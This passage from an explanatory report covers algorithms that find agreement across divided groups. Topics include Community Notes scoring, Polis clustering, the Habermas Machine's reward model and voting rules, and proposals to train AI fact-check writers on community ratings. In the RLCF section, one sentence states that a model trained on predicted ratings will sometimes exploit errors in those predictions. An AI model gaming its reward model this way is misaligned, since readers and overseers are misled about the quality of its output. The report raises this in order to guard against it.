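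In the 2022 system, a note scoring −0.08 or below counted as "not helpful", and one scoring between −0.08 and 0.40 needed more ratings. The model has already subtracted the general tendency to approve from these scores, so 0.40 does not mean 40 per cent approval. If the global and rater intercepts in the worked example added up to 0.30, subtracting them would leave P with 0.30, Q with 0.50 and Z with 0.52, and only Q and Z would pass. *Community Notes by X*, a walkthrough of the published algorithm, adds that the threshold rises to 0.50 if enough raters attach the same negative tag to a note.

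Of the 1.85 million notes in the January 2025 data that Selvam and colleagues analysed, 7.9 per cent counted as helpful, 4.0 per cent counted as not helpful, and 88.1 per cent still needed more ratings. The low share of helpful notes is partly deliberate. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavy penalty on intercepts because they considered showing a bad note more harmful than failing to show a good one.

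The penalty also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain that the pull towards zero stays the same however many people rate a note, while the evidence against it grows with each rating. In the simplest case, where the raters' factors average zero, the note intercept is

$$i_n = \frac{N}{N + c}\,\bar e$$

where $N$ is the number of ratings, $\bar e$ is how far they exceed the other intercepts on average, and $c$ is the fixed strength of the penalty. Take $\bar e = 0.6$ and $c = 3$. With five ratings the note scores 0.38 and stays hidden, but with 50 equally favourable ratings it scores 0.57 and appears.

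Li and Bakker recomputed scores for notes on several hundred posts using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, which left about eight ratings per note. About 2 per cent of notes then reached the threshold, compared with between 13 and 18 per cent in the full data. Li and Bakker attribute the drop to the smaller number of ratings. A low score can therefore mean that people disliked a note, that only one side liked it, or that hardly anyone has seen it.

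The penalties also determine where zero lies. The worked example places it halfway between the camps, and the ranking depends on that. If both camps shift by 0.3, so that A stands at −0.2 and B at +0.8, P's intercept becomes 0.84, which equals its plain average and puts P back in first place. The ratings alone cannot fix the zero point, because shifting every rater factor and adjusting each note intercept to match leaves all the predictions unchanged. The penalty on rater factors is smallest when the factors average zero, which pulls the zero point towards the larger camp, although the penalty on note intercepts may pull it elsewhere. If a platform's raters lean heavily to one side, its scores may reward agreement between the camps less than the formula suggests.

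### Comparison with a simple supermajority

Birdwatch originally used a supermajority rule, which recommended a note when 84 per cent of its ratings were "helpful", regardless of who gave them. To test whether the new matrix factorisation model did better, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 7,387 Twitter users from outside Birdwatch in December 2021. Some saw a misleading tweet alone and others saw it with a note. Notes selected by the supermajority rule made people 22 per cent less likely to agree with the tweet, the same effect as for all the notes in the survey. Notes selected by matrix factorisation made them 41 per cent less likely to agree. Democrats rated the matrix factorisation notes about three percentage points more helpful than notes from the simpler methods, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful.

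This is encouraging, but 41 per cent is probably an overestimate. The survey covered only 38 notes, and the researchers used it to choose among eight candidate algorithms, so the chosen algorithm may have done well partly by chance. In a second survey in April 2022, with 15,935 people and 46 notes, the effect was about 26 per cent. That survey used a lower threshold for notes, which could also explain some of the drop, and it did not include a comparison with the supermajority rule.

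Support was also uneven, with nearly 80 per cent of Democrats but only about half of Republicans finding the selected notes helpful. The bridging score was an improvement on a raw vote count, but it did not bring the two parties close to equal approval.

### Who defines the groups

Computing the minimum or the product requires dividing participants into groups first. Remesh's organisers usually specify the groups in advance, for example Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding project. This lets them focus on the conflict they care about, but the score does not reflect any other division among the participants.

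Polis groups participants by their votes. It estimates missing votes, reduces each person's voting record to a point on a plane, and groups nearby points using a clustering method called k-means. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes the results as subsets of participants who tend to agree with each other. The organisation warns in its account of the product that scores can vary significantly with the groups chosen, so the choice of clustering method partly determines whose disagreement counts.

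Wojcik and colleagues place people on a continuous scale rather than in clusters, so they don't have to decide where to divide the groups. Baxter and colleagues stress that the scale comes purely from rating histories and that nobody defined it as political. In practice, it closely matches political leaning, and Li and Bakker treat negative factors as left-leaning and positive ones as right-leaning. Meta's *Community Notes*, a page about the similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, also mentions people's ratings as a clue to whether contributors have different views.

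Groups inferred from ratings depend on what people rated. If most notes concern party politics, the main division will be partisan, and a dispute between cyclists and lorry drivers may not show up. Ratings are also weak evidence of how people feel towards each other, so two groups that detest each other but rate notes alike would count as undivided. Ovadya and Thorburn call hostility between groups affective polarisation and distinguish it from ideological polarisation, which is a difference in policy positions.

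Scores can hide a small group's objections when its members are counted as part of a larger group. Suppose ten members of camp A use wheelchairs and depend on a dial-a-ride bus, and comment M proposes to end that service to pay for speed cameras. Those ten reject M and the other 90 people approve. The ten vote with camp A on nearly everything else, so grouping people by their votes places them in camp A. Camp A's approval rate for M is then 0.875, and camp B's is 1.00. M scores 0.875 under the minimum and the product and 0.94 on the fitted line, and it beats Z under all three. If organisers had made the ten a group of their own, the same votes would give M a minimum of 0 and a smoothed product of about 0.08, moving it from first place to last.

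Not every small group needs its own category. Under the minimum or the product, each additional group gets a near-veto. With enough groups, hardly any proposal with content would score well, and the scores of platitudes like Z would fall least.

Blair and colleagues propose replacing the single division with many, one for each comment in the conversation, which splits the participants into those who approve of that comment and those who do not. They score a comment by how well it does on both sides of each split, then average over all the splits. In their smallest example, four of six people approve of comment $x$. Of the two people who approve of comment $y$, one also approves of $x$, and of the four who do not approve of $y$, three approve of $x$. The approval rates for $x$ on this split are therefore ½ and ¾, which gives it a score of ½ under the minimum and ⅜ under the product.

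If someone had posted a comment defending the dial-a-ride service and only the ten wheelchair users had approved of it, M would score 0 on that split. The ten would lower M's average but could not veto M. The size of the drop would depend on how many comments touched on the bus, since an issue that attracts 50 comments contributes 50 splits. Weighting issues this way seems a sensible default, but people who post a lot can influence which divisions count.

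One of their measures, pairwise disagreement, doesn't require dividing participants into groups. It adds up how often each pair of people who approve of a comment disagrees about other comments. In tests on French presidential election data and Polis conversations, their measures were considerably more robust to missing votes than Polis's method, which relies on a single clustering of participants. This matters because most participants vote on only a small share of the comments.

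In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues examined 70 million links shared on Facebook and found that a naive bridging score could push down links on controversial topics. An informative item on abortion may score lower than an ordinary item on gardening simply because people disagree more about abortion.

### Whose ratings count

The 2022 version of the Community Notes algorithm first fitted the model and gave each note a provisional label. It then dropped raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66 per cent of the time, along with people who had written too many unhelpful notes, and refitted the model to the remaining ratings. These filters removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings.

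The filter was meant to exclude careless or hostile raters, but it can't easily distinguish them from people with an unusual but sincere view. The wheelchair users might regularly reject notes that left and right both like, and could then lose their influence entirely. *Community Notes by X* objects that the filter gives people two contradictory tasks, rating notes honestly and predicting what everyone else will decide. It suggests collecting the rating and the prediction separately, which seems better.

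Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, object instead that the model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology. They propose a variant that weights raters differently, which they hope will need fewer ratings and be harder to manipulate. Any such weighting needs a definition of a good rater, which again affects whose disagreement can hold an item back.

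### One dimension or several

The rater factor in Community Notes is a single number, so the model places all raters on one line. Wojcik and colleagues chose this because they had little data, with a median of four ratings per note and eight per rater. Adding a second factor reduced the error on unseen ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073, and it made the results harder to interpret and reproduce. The researchers expected to add dimensions as the number of contributors grew.

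X still used one dimension in 2026, although the public data by then contained well over 100 million ratings. Selvam and colleagues explain that additional dimensions may capture writing style, tone or humour instead of meaningful ideological differences. The model is fitted to predict ratings, and the patterns that best predict them need not reflect viewpoints. The strongest pattern on X is political, but the next strongest could be how much people like humour.

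Suppose the model learned a humour dimension as well as a political one, and a funny, accurate note won approval from left and right, mostly from people who enjoy jokes. With only the political dimension, the note would score well because people on both sides approved of it. With both dimensions, the model would attribute part of that approval to a shared taste for humour, and the note's intercept would be lower unless people who dislike jokes also approved. Writers would then have to bridge a difference in taste, which nobody intended the system to require.

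However, scoring agreement along a single dimension has its own drawback. *Community Notes by X* criticises the use of left-right agreement as a stand-in for good information, which may suit some subjects and not others. In a dispute between two regions of a country, each region may have supporters on the left and the right. If only people from one region rate a note, it can score highly for agreement across a political divide unrelated to the dispute. Organisers could define the relevant divide by hand, as they do on Remesh, but on a site that covers every subject, they would need to know in advance which disputes the notes will be about.

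## Training AI mediators on the approval of a group

Polis and Community Notes compute their scores from approval that people have already given. An AI mediator writes the text itself and has to choose among drafts that nobody in the group has read, so it must predict what each member would think of each draft and combine the predictions. The members then need some way to correct the result.

### How a session runs

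The Habermas Machine, which grew out of Bakker and colleagues' system, has the most developed version of this procedure. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe experiments in which groups of about five people in Britain worked through three questions in an hour without talking to each other. On a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, a session went like this:

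1. Each member privately wrote an opinion of 10 to 200 words. The average was 65.
2. A writing model read the question and all the opinions and produced 16 candidate group statements.
3. A reward model read one member's opinion and predicted how that member would rank the 16 candidates. It did this for every member.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings and picked a winner. The system ran steps 2 to 4 several times to get several winners.
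5. The members rated and ranked these winners themselves, and the same voting rule chose one.
6. Each member privately wrote a critique of the chosen statement.
7. The system wrote and selected new statements using the critiques as well as the opinions. The members ranked the new statements and finally chose between the first winner and the revised one.

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out that this involves voting on two levels. A simulated election picks one draft out of 16, and the members then vote on four such winners. The members therefore never see 60 of the 64 drafts, and they rely on the reward model to discard the right ones.

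The winning text can go beyond summarising the members' views. In one session on whether voting should be compulsory, included in the study's supplementary materials, the machine generated a proposal that none of the members had suggested, which was for the government to raise turnout without coercion. Four of the five members finished the session opposed to fining people who don't vote.

### What the researchers trained

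Bakker and colleagues started with 152 handwritten questions, had a language model generate 3,500 more in the same style, and kept 2,922 after checking them by hand. They recruited 3,211 people in 746 groups, at a total cost of about £46,000. The first round had no reward model, so a prompted language model wrote the statements and people rated them for quality and agreement. The researchers then fine-tuned the writing model on statements with an average quality rating of at least 6 out of 7, trained the reward model on the agreement ratings, and repeated the cycle.

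They ignored agreement when choosing texts for the writing model because they wanted it to keep producing drafts with a range of stances for the reward model to choose from. The group's approval therefore affected the choice of draft at run time but did not directly train the writing model. The Habermas Machine divides the work in the same way, but most of its components are changed.

| | System of 2022 | Habermas Machine |
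|---|---|---|
| Writing model | 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on statements that people rated as high quality | Same size and method |
| Reward model | Learns from pairs of agreement ratings | 1.4 billion parameters, learns mainly from pairs of ranked statements |
| Choice among 16 drafts | Highest average predicted score | Vote over predicted rankings |
| Members' part after giving opinions | Rate statements | Rank statements, write critiques, rank the revisions |

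The data for the Habermas Machine's writing model came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions over several rounds of collection. The study as a whole had 5,734 participants.

A vote at run time can only choose from the drafts on offer. If none of the 16 drafts about speed limits asks for lower limits, no voting rule can restore that request. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine had no special mechanism for producing a representative set of candidates and only avoided proposing exactly the same text twice.

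### Tests of the 2022 system

People preferred the 2022 system's statements to those of prompted models more than 70 per cent of the time. Bakker and colleagues also compared the statements with the opinions that the other members of each group had written. Participants preferred their favourite statement to their favourite opinion 65 per cent of the time. On topics that were not used in training, they preferred the statement 59.5 per cent of the time.

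This result is weaker than it sounds, because people wrote the opinions to defend their own positions, while the group statement was designed to suit everyone. The test shows that a group statement can be more acceptable than any one member's view, but it doesn't show whether a person trying to write a compromise would have done as well.

A more informative test was whether the statements depended on the group at all, since any five people might approve of a well-written, moderate paragraph. The researchers generated some statements from only three or four of a group's five opinions, without telling the members. Members whose opinions the system had not read agreed with the statement less, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95 per cent interval 0.21 to 0.73). They rated its quality about as highly as the others did, so the gap was probably due to the statement's content rather than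 the quality of its writing.

The test is clever and the result is reassuring, though half a point is not a large difference. Much of the statements' appeal may still have come from qualities that anyone would like.

### From the average to the worst-off member

Bakker and colleagues took their aggregation rules from welfare economics, where a social welfare function turns the well-being of several people into one number. Their rules belong to a single family with an adjustable parameter, $\alpha$, that sets how much the rule cares about inequality:

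$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $u_i$ is member $i$'s predicted agreement. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula is the ordinary average, which economists call utilitarian. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the $n$th root of the product of the scores, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit it approaches the lowest score. This last rule is called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging a society by the condition of its worst-off members.

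In the earlier example, four members rate one statement 7 and the fifth rates it 1, while all five rate another statement 5. The second statement scores 5 at every $\alpha$. The first scores 5.8 at $\alpha = 0$, about 5.4 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and about 4.7 at $\alpha = 1$, so the winner changes when $\alpha$ is roughly 0.8. A designer cannot determine by experiment whether to set $\alpha$ above or below that point. In training, the researchers drew $\alpha$ at random so that the statements people rated would include the top-scoring statements under many different rules.

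All these rules need scores that mean the same thing for everyone. Bakker and colleagues assumed this for simplicity, but the way they trained the reward model does not guarantee it. In the standard form of such training, the model learns the probability that a person with opinion $o$ prefers statement $a$ to statement $b$:

$$P(a \succ b \mid o) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(o,a) - r(o,b))}}$$

The formula uses only the difference between one person's two scores, so adding 3 to every score for one member would not change the model's predictions of that member's choices. An average would still pick the same statement, since every candidate would gain equally. The Rawlsian rule might pick a different one, because that member might no longer have the lowest score. Scores also tend to be further apart for people whose choices are easy to predict, which gives those people more influence on an average.

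### Why rankings replaced summed scores

The Habermas Machine converts each member's predicted scores into a ranking, which avoids comparing the strength of one person's preference with another's. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues prefer rankings because such comparisons are questionable in themselves and leave a system more open to people who overstate how much they like or dislike an option.

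Suppose five members score two drafts, and the draft with the higher total wins. Four of them give draft X a 5 and draft Y a 4, while the fifth gives X a 4 and Y a 6. X wins by 24 points to 22. If the fifth member exaggerates his preference by giving X a 1 and Y a 7, Y wins by 23 to 21. On a ranked ballot, the most he can do for Y is rank it first, as he would if he were honest, and X wins by four votes to one.

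A group member can't enter false scores in the machine's simulated election, because the reward model predicts them from his written opinion. He could still try to write an opinion so vehement that the model predicts extreme scores for him, but converting the scores to a ranking limits what he would gain. The conversion doesn't rule out tactical ranking, since with three or more drafts a member may be able to help his favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

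The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the candidates two at a time. A statement that beats every other one wins, but sometimes no statement does. Suppose that in a group of nine, four members rank three statements in the order A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; and three rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method compares chains of these victories, and a chain's strength is the smallest winning vote in it. A's chain to C through B has a strength of 6, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 5, so A wins.

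Tessler and colleagues chose a voting rule that satisfies independence of clones, which means that very similar candidates do not split the vote. Under a rule that counted only first places, an idea could lose because its supporters were divided among a dozen near-identical drafts, which is a real danger when one model writes all the candidates.

Rankings also have a drawback, because they don't record how strongly each member prefers one option to another. In the example above, X wins by four votes to one whether the fifth member mildly prefers Y or finds X intolerable.

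### What the trials of the Habermas Machine found

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for each statement that their group liked best. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human mediator's 44 per cent, a modest margin over people who were not professionals. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

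A group of 155 raters who had taken no part in the discussions found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

Participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements, and this may have affected their answers. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this point in a letter to Science in May 2025. MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises their suspicion that people may trust the machine because they misunderstand its design, including how it ranks statements. Someone who thinks the machine is neutral may accept a statement that they would have argued with if a neighbour had written it.

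The critiques improved the statements. In three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. People might like a text more just because they have worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 participants. All of them wrote critiques, but the machine used the critiques for only some of the new statements. The groups ranked those statements higher than the ones written without them.

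The researchers tested the machine with parts removed and found that the simulated election mattered most for endorsement. The election includes both the reward model and the voting rule, so this result supports the general approach of predicting people's preferences and selecting a statement based on them. It does not show that the Schulze method produces better statements than averaging would.

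The quality of the predictions probably matters more than the rule. The small reward model was better at the task than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that the researchers prompted without further training. The 2026 paper attributes this mainly to the reward model's training on people's preferences for group statements. Prompted models have improved a great deal since, so the gap may have closed.

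### Whether groups became less divided

Tessler and colleagues measured how divided a group was by the gap between the share of its members who agreed with a position and the share who disagreed. A group split four to one scores 60 percentage points. This gap grew by about eight points on average over a session, which means that groups became less divided. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

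To test whether reading other people's opinions was enough to bring views closer, the researchers had 372 more people read and rate each other's opinions with no mediator. The index did not change. In rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, views converged about as much as they did with the machine. The benefit may come from having a common text drafted, whether by a person or a machine.

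A rise in the index also does not show which side moved. The side that started as the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. Some of the fall in division therefore came from dissenters moving to the majority's side. They did so in private, which rules out some kinds of social pressure, but the index would also have risen if they had merely given up.

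The researchers then organised an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and the researchers found some evidence that separate groups moved in the same direction on five of them. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, for example, while views on Brexit did not change.

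Separate groups might converge because people reason alike when they hear the same arguments, or because one model leaned the same way in every group. The researchers found no significant link between the direction the statements leaned and the direction the groups moved. But the estimate was positive and came from only about 125 discussions, so the test could have missed a small influence.

### How minorities fared

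To see whose views a statement reflected, Tessler and colleagues used a language model to convert each opinion and group statement into a list of numbers, which they used to place it on a line between "yes, we should" and "no, we should not". They then estimated how much weight the majority's and the minority's opinions would each need for their mixture to match the group statement's position. The minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. The researchers think that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to object, and the revision then moves towards the minority.

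This is good evidence that the machine did not routinely ignore dissenters. But we can learn little about a statement's details from its position on a line between yes and no. The speed-limit statement could be at a fair point on that line and still leave out the request for lower limits.

Chooi and colleagues object that the finding holds only on average. The Schulze method is majoritarian, so in any particular group a slight majority can override everyone else. They want a guarantee for every group, and they use the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981. Under this standard, a set of members can block a statement if they all prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it, and the larger the set, the smaller the share required. For example, 30 per cent of the members can block a statement if they all prefer the same 70 per cent of the alternatives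 to it.

In a group of five with 16 drafts, one member could block any draft if he preferred at least 13 others to it, so he could rule out his bottom three. Two members could block a draft if they both preferred the same ten others to it. This lets a member avoid the drafts he likes least but not force his favourite through, which seems close to what people mean by common ground.

Chooi and colleagues also think that independence of clones can be harmful. Suppose the writing model produces 99 neutral statements that everyone regards as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, the Schulze method selects it, because the 99 count as a single alternative. Under the veto rule, any minority larger than 1 per cent of the group could block the insulting statement.

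A drawback is that the writing model's habits gain political influence, because how often it produces a type of statement determines how many people it takes to block the alternatives. Chooi and colleagues accept that participants would have to find that mix of statements broadly acceptable. Applying the standard can take fairly little information from each person. The researchers' algorithm draws a sample of statements, and people only have to pick their least favourite from a set. The number of questions grows roughly with $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the error allowed in the share of alternatives that a blocking group needs, so halving the error takes about four times as many questions.

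In their tests, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of the standard. ChatGPT generated both the statements and the imaginary voters' preferences, so the tests show that the problem can occur but not how often it would occur among real people.

### Building fairness into the writing

All these rules act on finished drafts. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, argue that this gives too much influence to the model that writes the drafts, because its biases shape what the group can choose from. They instead apply the aggregation rule at each token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes.

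Each member $i$ has a language model that stands in for them, for example one prompted with their opinion. At every step, each of these models gives a probability $\pi_i$ for each possible next token. A statement $X$ is worth more to a member if that member's model would have been likely to write it, and the statement as a whole gets the value it has for the least satisfied member:

$$\mathrm{EW}(X) = \min_i \sum_{t} \beta \log \pi_i(a_t \mid s_{t-1})$$

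Here $a_t$ is the token chosen at step $t$, $s_{t-1}$ is the text so far, and $\beta$ is a constant.

Suppose the speed-limit statement so far reads "We should" and only two members matter. One member's model gives the continuation "lower the limits" a probability of 0.60, and the other's gives it 0.05. For "enforce the limits better", the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.25. Choosing by the average would select lowering the limits, by 0.325 to 0.275, while choosing by the less satisfied member's probability would select better enforcement, by 0.25 to 0.05. Because a good first phrase can lead to a bad sentence, the method searches ahead and compares several continuations before choosing one.

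Blair and Larson report that their search served the worst-off member better than the Habermas Machine did, and that giving the Habermas Machine more candidate drafts brought no clear gain. If these results hold up, steering a model works better than drawing more drafts from it. Best-of-n selection also risks over-optimising the score.

But the worst-off member in these comparisons is a language model, and people don't always accept a text that resembles what they would write. They might also welcome an opponent's concession that is very unlike their own prose. The plain score also falls with every token added, so it favours short statements. The Habermas Machine's supplementary materials also suggest that probability is an imperfect guide to approval. Ranking statements by the probability Gemini assigned to them predicted people's rankings better than chance, but worse than the reward model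 that had learned from people's choices.

### What is lost when the raters are simulated

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that Polis collects votes, whereas the Habermas Machine infers most of them. Inference makes the method quick, because members don't have to rank all 64 drafts themselves. It also makes each member's influence depend on how well a model interprets a paragraph of about 65 words.

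The reward model may predict some members' preferences less accurately than others'. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues compare such a model to a confusing ballot. They single out people who struggle to put their views into words, members of underrepresented groups, and those who don't naturally write in standard English. A fair voting rule cannot correct for this, because it counts inaccurate ballots the same as accurate ones. Because the same model fills in every ballot, its errors may also be biased in the same direction instead of cancelling out. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing members their predicted rankings so that they can correct them, and asking a member for more detail when the prediction is uncertain.

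A related task provides some direct evidence of unequal accuracy. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, fine-tuned six models on Brazilians' choices between policies from the 2022 presidential election and had them predict choices they had not seen. The models were more accurate than a baseline that assumed people always side with their preferred candidate. However, they were more accurate for liberal and more educated participants. In some cases, a model gave the same answer less than 70 per cent of the time when the two options swapped places.

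In the Habermas Machine, people have the final say because they rank the finalists and write critiques. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system that delegates more to AI. Each participant has an AI representative that can read all the opinions in a deliberation and write a new candidate statement if it judges that the existing ones miss an important position. All the representatives then rank the candidates, and the Schulze method picks the winner. Letting every representative write drafts partly addresses Blair and Larson's worry about a single writer. But the representatives' rankings determine the winner, which the participants themselves may not find agreeable.

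Simulation is most tempting for large groups. Tessler and colleagues tested groups of up to five, and they fear that a statement optimised for endorsement by thousands could be short, bland and empty. They propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and combining those statements in two further stages. People could check the result at each stage. But a view held by one person in ten might disappear at every table, and it would then be missing from the later stages even though 100 people held it.

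The second part of Gudiño-Rosero's thesis replaces human participants with AI agents representing members of the Swiss parliament, built from the members' votes, speeches and other documents between 2003 and 2023. For 12 proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026, a mediator drafted a statement meant to bridge the views within a party, and the agents of that party's lawmakers rated and criticised it over several rounds. The statements often covered more of the range of views within the party than its official communications did, mainly in left and centre-leaning parties.

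The comparison slightly favours the agents, because they could consult the lawmakers' records, which supplied the range of views, while a party's press release usually aims to present one position rather than show disagreement. The method looks useful for finding out what a party's members have said over 20 years. It is much less convincing as a measure of agreement, because a lawmaker can change her mind after hearing a colleague's argument, trade her support for something else, or refuse to sign a text that her record suggests she would like.

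## Training AI writers on ratings from a divided community

The Habermas Machine has to predict a member's preferences from one short opinion. Much more data is available to a system that writes fact-checking notes for X, because X publishes people's Community Notes ratings, and the rater factor already summarises how each person tends to rate. Li and colleagues, three of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose training AI note writers on these ratings through reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF).

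### The RLCF proposal

In their design, people and language models both write notes, and all the notes enter the same pool, but only people rate them. The ratings decide which notes X publishes, and they also become training data for the models. The training would work like this:

1. A reward model learns from past ratings to predict how different types of rater would rate a given note.
2. The writing model drafts a note, and the reward model predicts the ratings it would get from a wide range of raters.
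3. The system combines these predictions into an expected note intercept, the score that Community Notes uses to decide on publication.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the writing model so that it produces drafts with a high expected intercept more often.
5. The writing model also earns a reward for novelty, for example when a note has an unusual style or draws on a different line of research.

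For example, a post might announce that President Biden would cancel medical debt for millions of Americans if re-elected. A blunt draft says only that he lacks the power to do so, and the reward model predicts average ratings of 0.3 from left-leaning raters and 0.9 from right-leaning ones. A fuller draft adds that his administration plans to ban medical debt from credit reports, and the predictions are 0.7 and 0.8. If the two types of rater are equally far from zero, the fitted line's height at zero is 0.60 for the blunt draft and 0.75 for the fuller one. Before penalties, the fuller draft's reward is therefore 0.15 higher, so training makes text like it more likely.

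A note's final score depends partly on how many people see and rate it. In the earlier example of the penalty, a note scored 0.38 with five favourable ratings and 0.57 with 50. Training the reward model to predict final scores would be simpler, but the model would partly learn which notes many people happen to see. If it predicts individual ratings instead, the system can score every draft using the same number of simulated raters. The model also has more examples to learn from, since a note has one final score but often dozens of ratings, and a designer can change how ratings are aggregated without retraining it.

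The novelty reward is meant to prevent the drift towards blandness that Li and colleagues expect. They want the model to keep trying approaches that might be better than the known ones, partly by learning from notes that people have written. They leave open how to measure novelty and how much weight to give it. The weight is difficult to choose because a heavy one would reward notes for being odd and a light one would change little.

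Li and colleagues leave rating to people because they think public trust in Community Notes depends on who evaluates the notes, regardless of who drafts them. If a company's model both wrote and approved the notes, the system would resemble the top-down fact-checking that many people distrust. Another reason is that a model trained to write notes using predicted ratings will sometimes exploit errors in the predictions, which ratings from real people can reveal. Li and colleagues would also let raters explain their ratings in their own words, so that a model could revise a note at once and learn from the criticism later.

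Nobody appears to have published a note writer trained in this way, so RLCF remains a proposal. Two related projects train on a community's feedback, but neither uses a bridging score. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the name RLCF for a method that learns from citations, whether or not the people citing a paper usually disagree. *LLUMI* (2026) describes a model that writes supportive replies to people posting about their mental health on Reddit. Its developers trained it partly on each comment's upvotes minus its downvotes. A comment with 60 upvotes and 40 downvotes gets the same net score as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes, even if all 40 downvotes come from the same group.

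### Selecting notes by predicted agreement

*Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a working system that already carries out the first three steps of RLCF. It uses predicted ratings to select a note and leaves the writing model unchanged. De and colleagues wanted to use the many notes that never appear. On 91 per cent of posts with a proposed note, no note had won enough support to be shown. The researchers suspected that some of these notes were too one-sided and that others each contained only part of the context a reader needed.

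Their system gives GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the post and various subsets of the notes people have proposed, and has it write 100 combined versions. A separate neural network predicts how each member of a simulated jury would rate each version. It takes numerical representations of the post and the note, plus the juror's rater factor and rater intercept, and returns the probabilities of "helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful". De and colleagues trained and tested the network on 2.1 million real ratings. It scored 0.85 on ratings not used in training, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

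The system draws each juror's rating at random according to these probabilities. Suppose each of 100 jurors has a 60 per cent chance of rating a note helpful and a 40 per cent chance of rating it not helpful. Taking the most likely answer each time would produce 100 helpful ratings, while drawing at random produces about 60, which is much closer to how real people would divide. The system then uses the Community Notes formula to calculate a note intercept from the simulated ratings. It discards any version that is biased or speculative, introduces a new link or exceeds 280 characters, and keeps the highest-scoring version that remains.

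For the medical debt post, the winning note said that Biden could not cancel the debt on his own authority, "as indicated by" the Supreme Court's ruling on student loans, and then mentioned the plan for credit reports. It combined two of the three notes that people had proposed, left out the flat prediction that "he's not going to do it", and was more balanced than any of them. However, applying the ruling to medical debt is an inference, which the system copied from one of the human notes without checking it.

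De and colleagues showed 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, pairs of notes on posts from a pool of 100. Participants preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2 per cent of the time. The comparison favours the Supernotes because the existing notes had not yet won enough support and because the researchers used only posts where their own model predicted that the Supernote would score higher and pass the 0.40 threshold for publication.

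Scored on the participants' actual ratings, the Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the existing notes 0.24. The Supernotes' average was still below the threshold that the model had predicted they would pass. The model may have overrated the drafts it selected. The penalty on notes with few ratings may also explain the shortfall, since each note in the experiment had only about five.

A follow-up with 20 people tested the selection step alone. They preferred the selected note to one chosen at random from the 100 versions 61.5 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 57 to 66). When both versions drew on the same human notes, the figure was 59.1 per cent, and the lower end of the interval was 50. Predicting the ratings therefore helps, but much of the advantage over human notes probably comes from having a language model combine them.

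### A field test on X

In these experiments, De and colleagues chose the posts and paid the raters. Since 2025, X has let outside developers submit AI-written notes to the live system, where volunteers rate them alongside other notes. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on this system from November 2025 to January 2026, and it published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

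The notes were written by a pipeline of prompted models, so the test does not show that RLCF works. xAI's Grok-4-fast was instructed to search the web and X for evidence from sources across the political spectrum. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. It skipped 29.0 per cent of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading and 6.9 per cent for lack of evidence. Automatic checks rejected notes with broken links or opinionated wording. Li and Bakker improved the pipeline by reading its failures and rewriting the instructions, without training either model on ratings. An RLCF writer would have to do better than this pipeline to justify the extra work of training.

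Raters in every political group preferred the AI notes to the human ones. On average, 79.6 per cent of left-leaning raters' ratings of an AI note were "helpful", against 68.1 per cent for a human note. The figures were 89.6 and 76.8 per cent among neutral raters, and 73.1 and 67.5 per cent among right-leaning raters.

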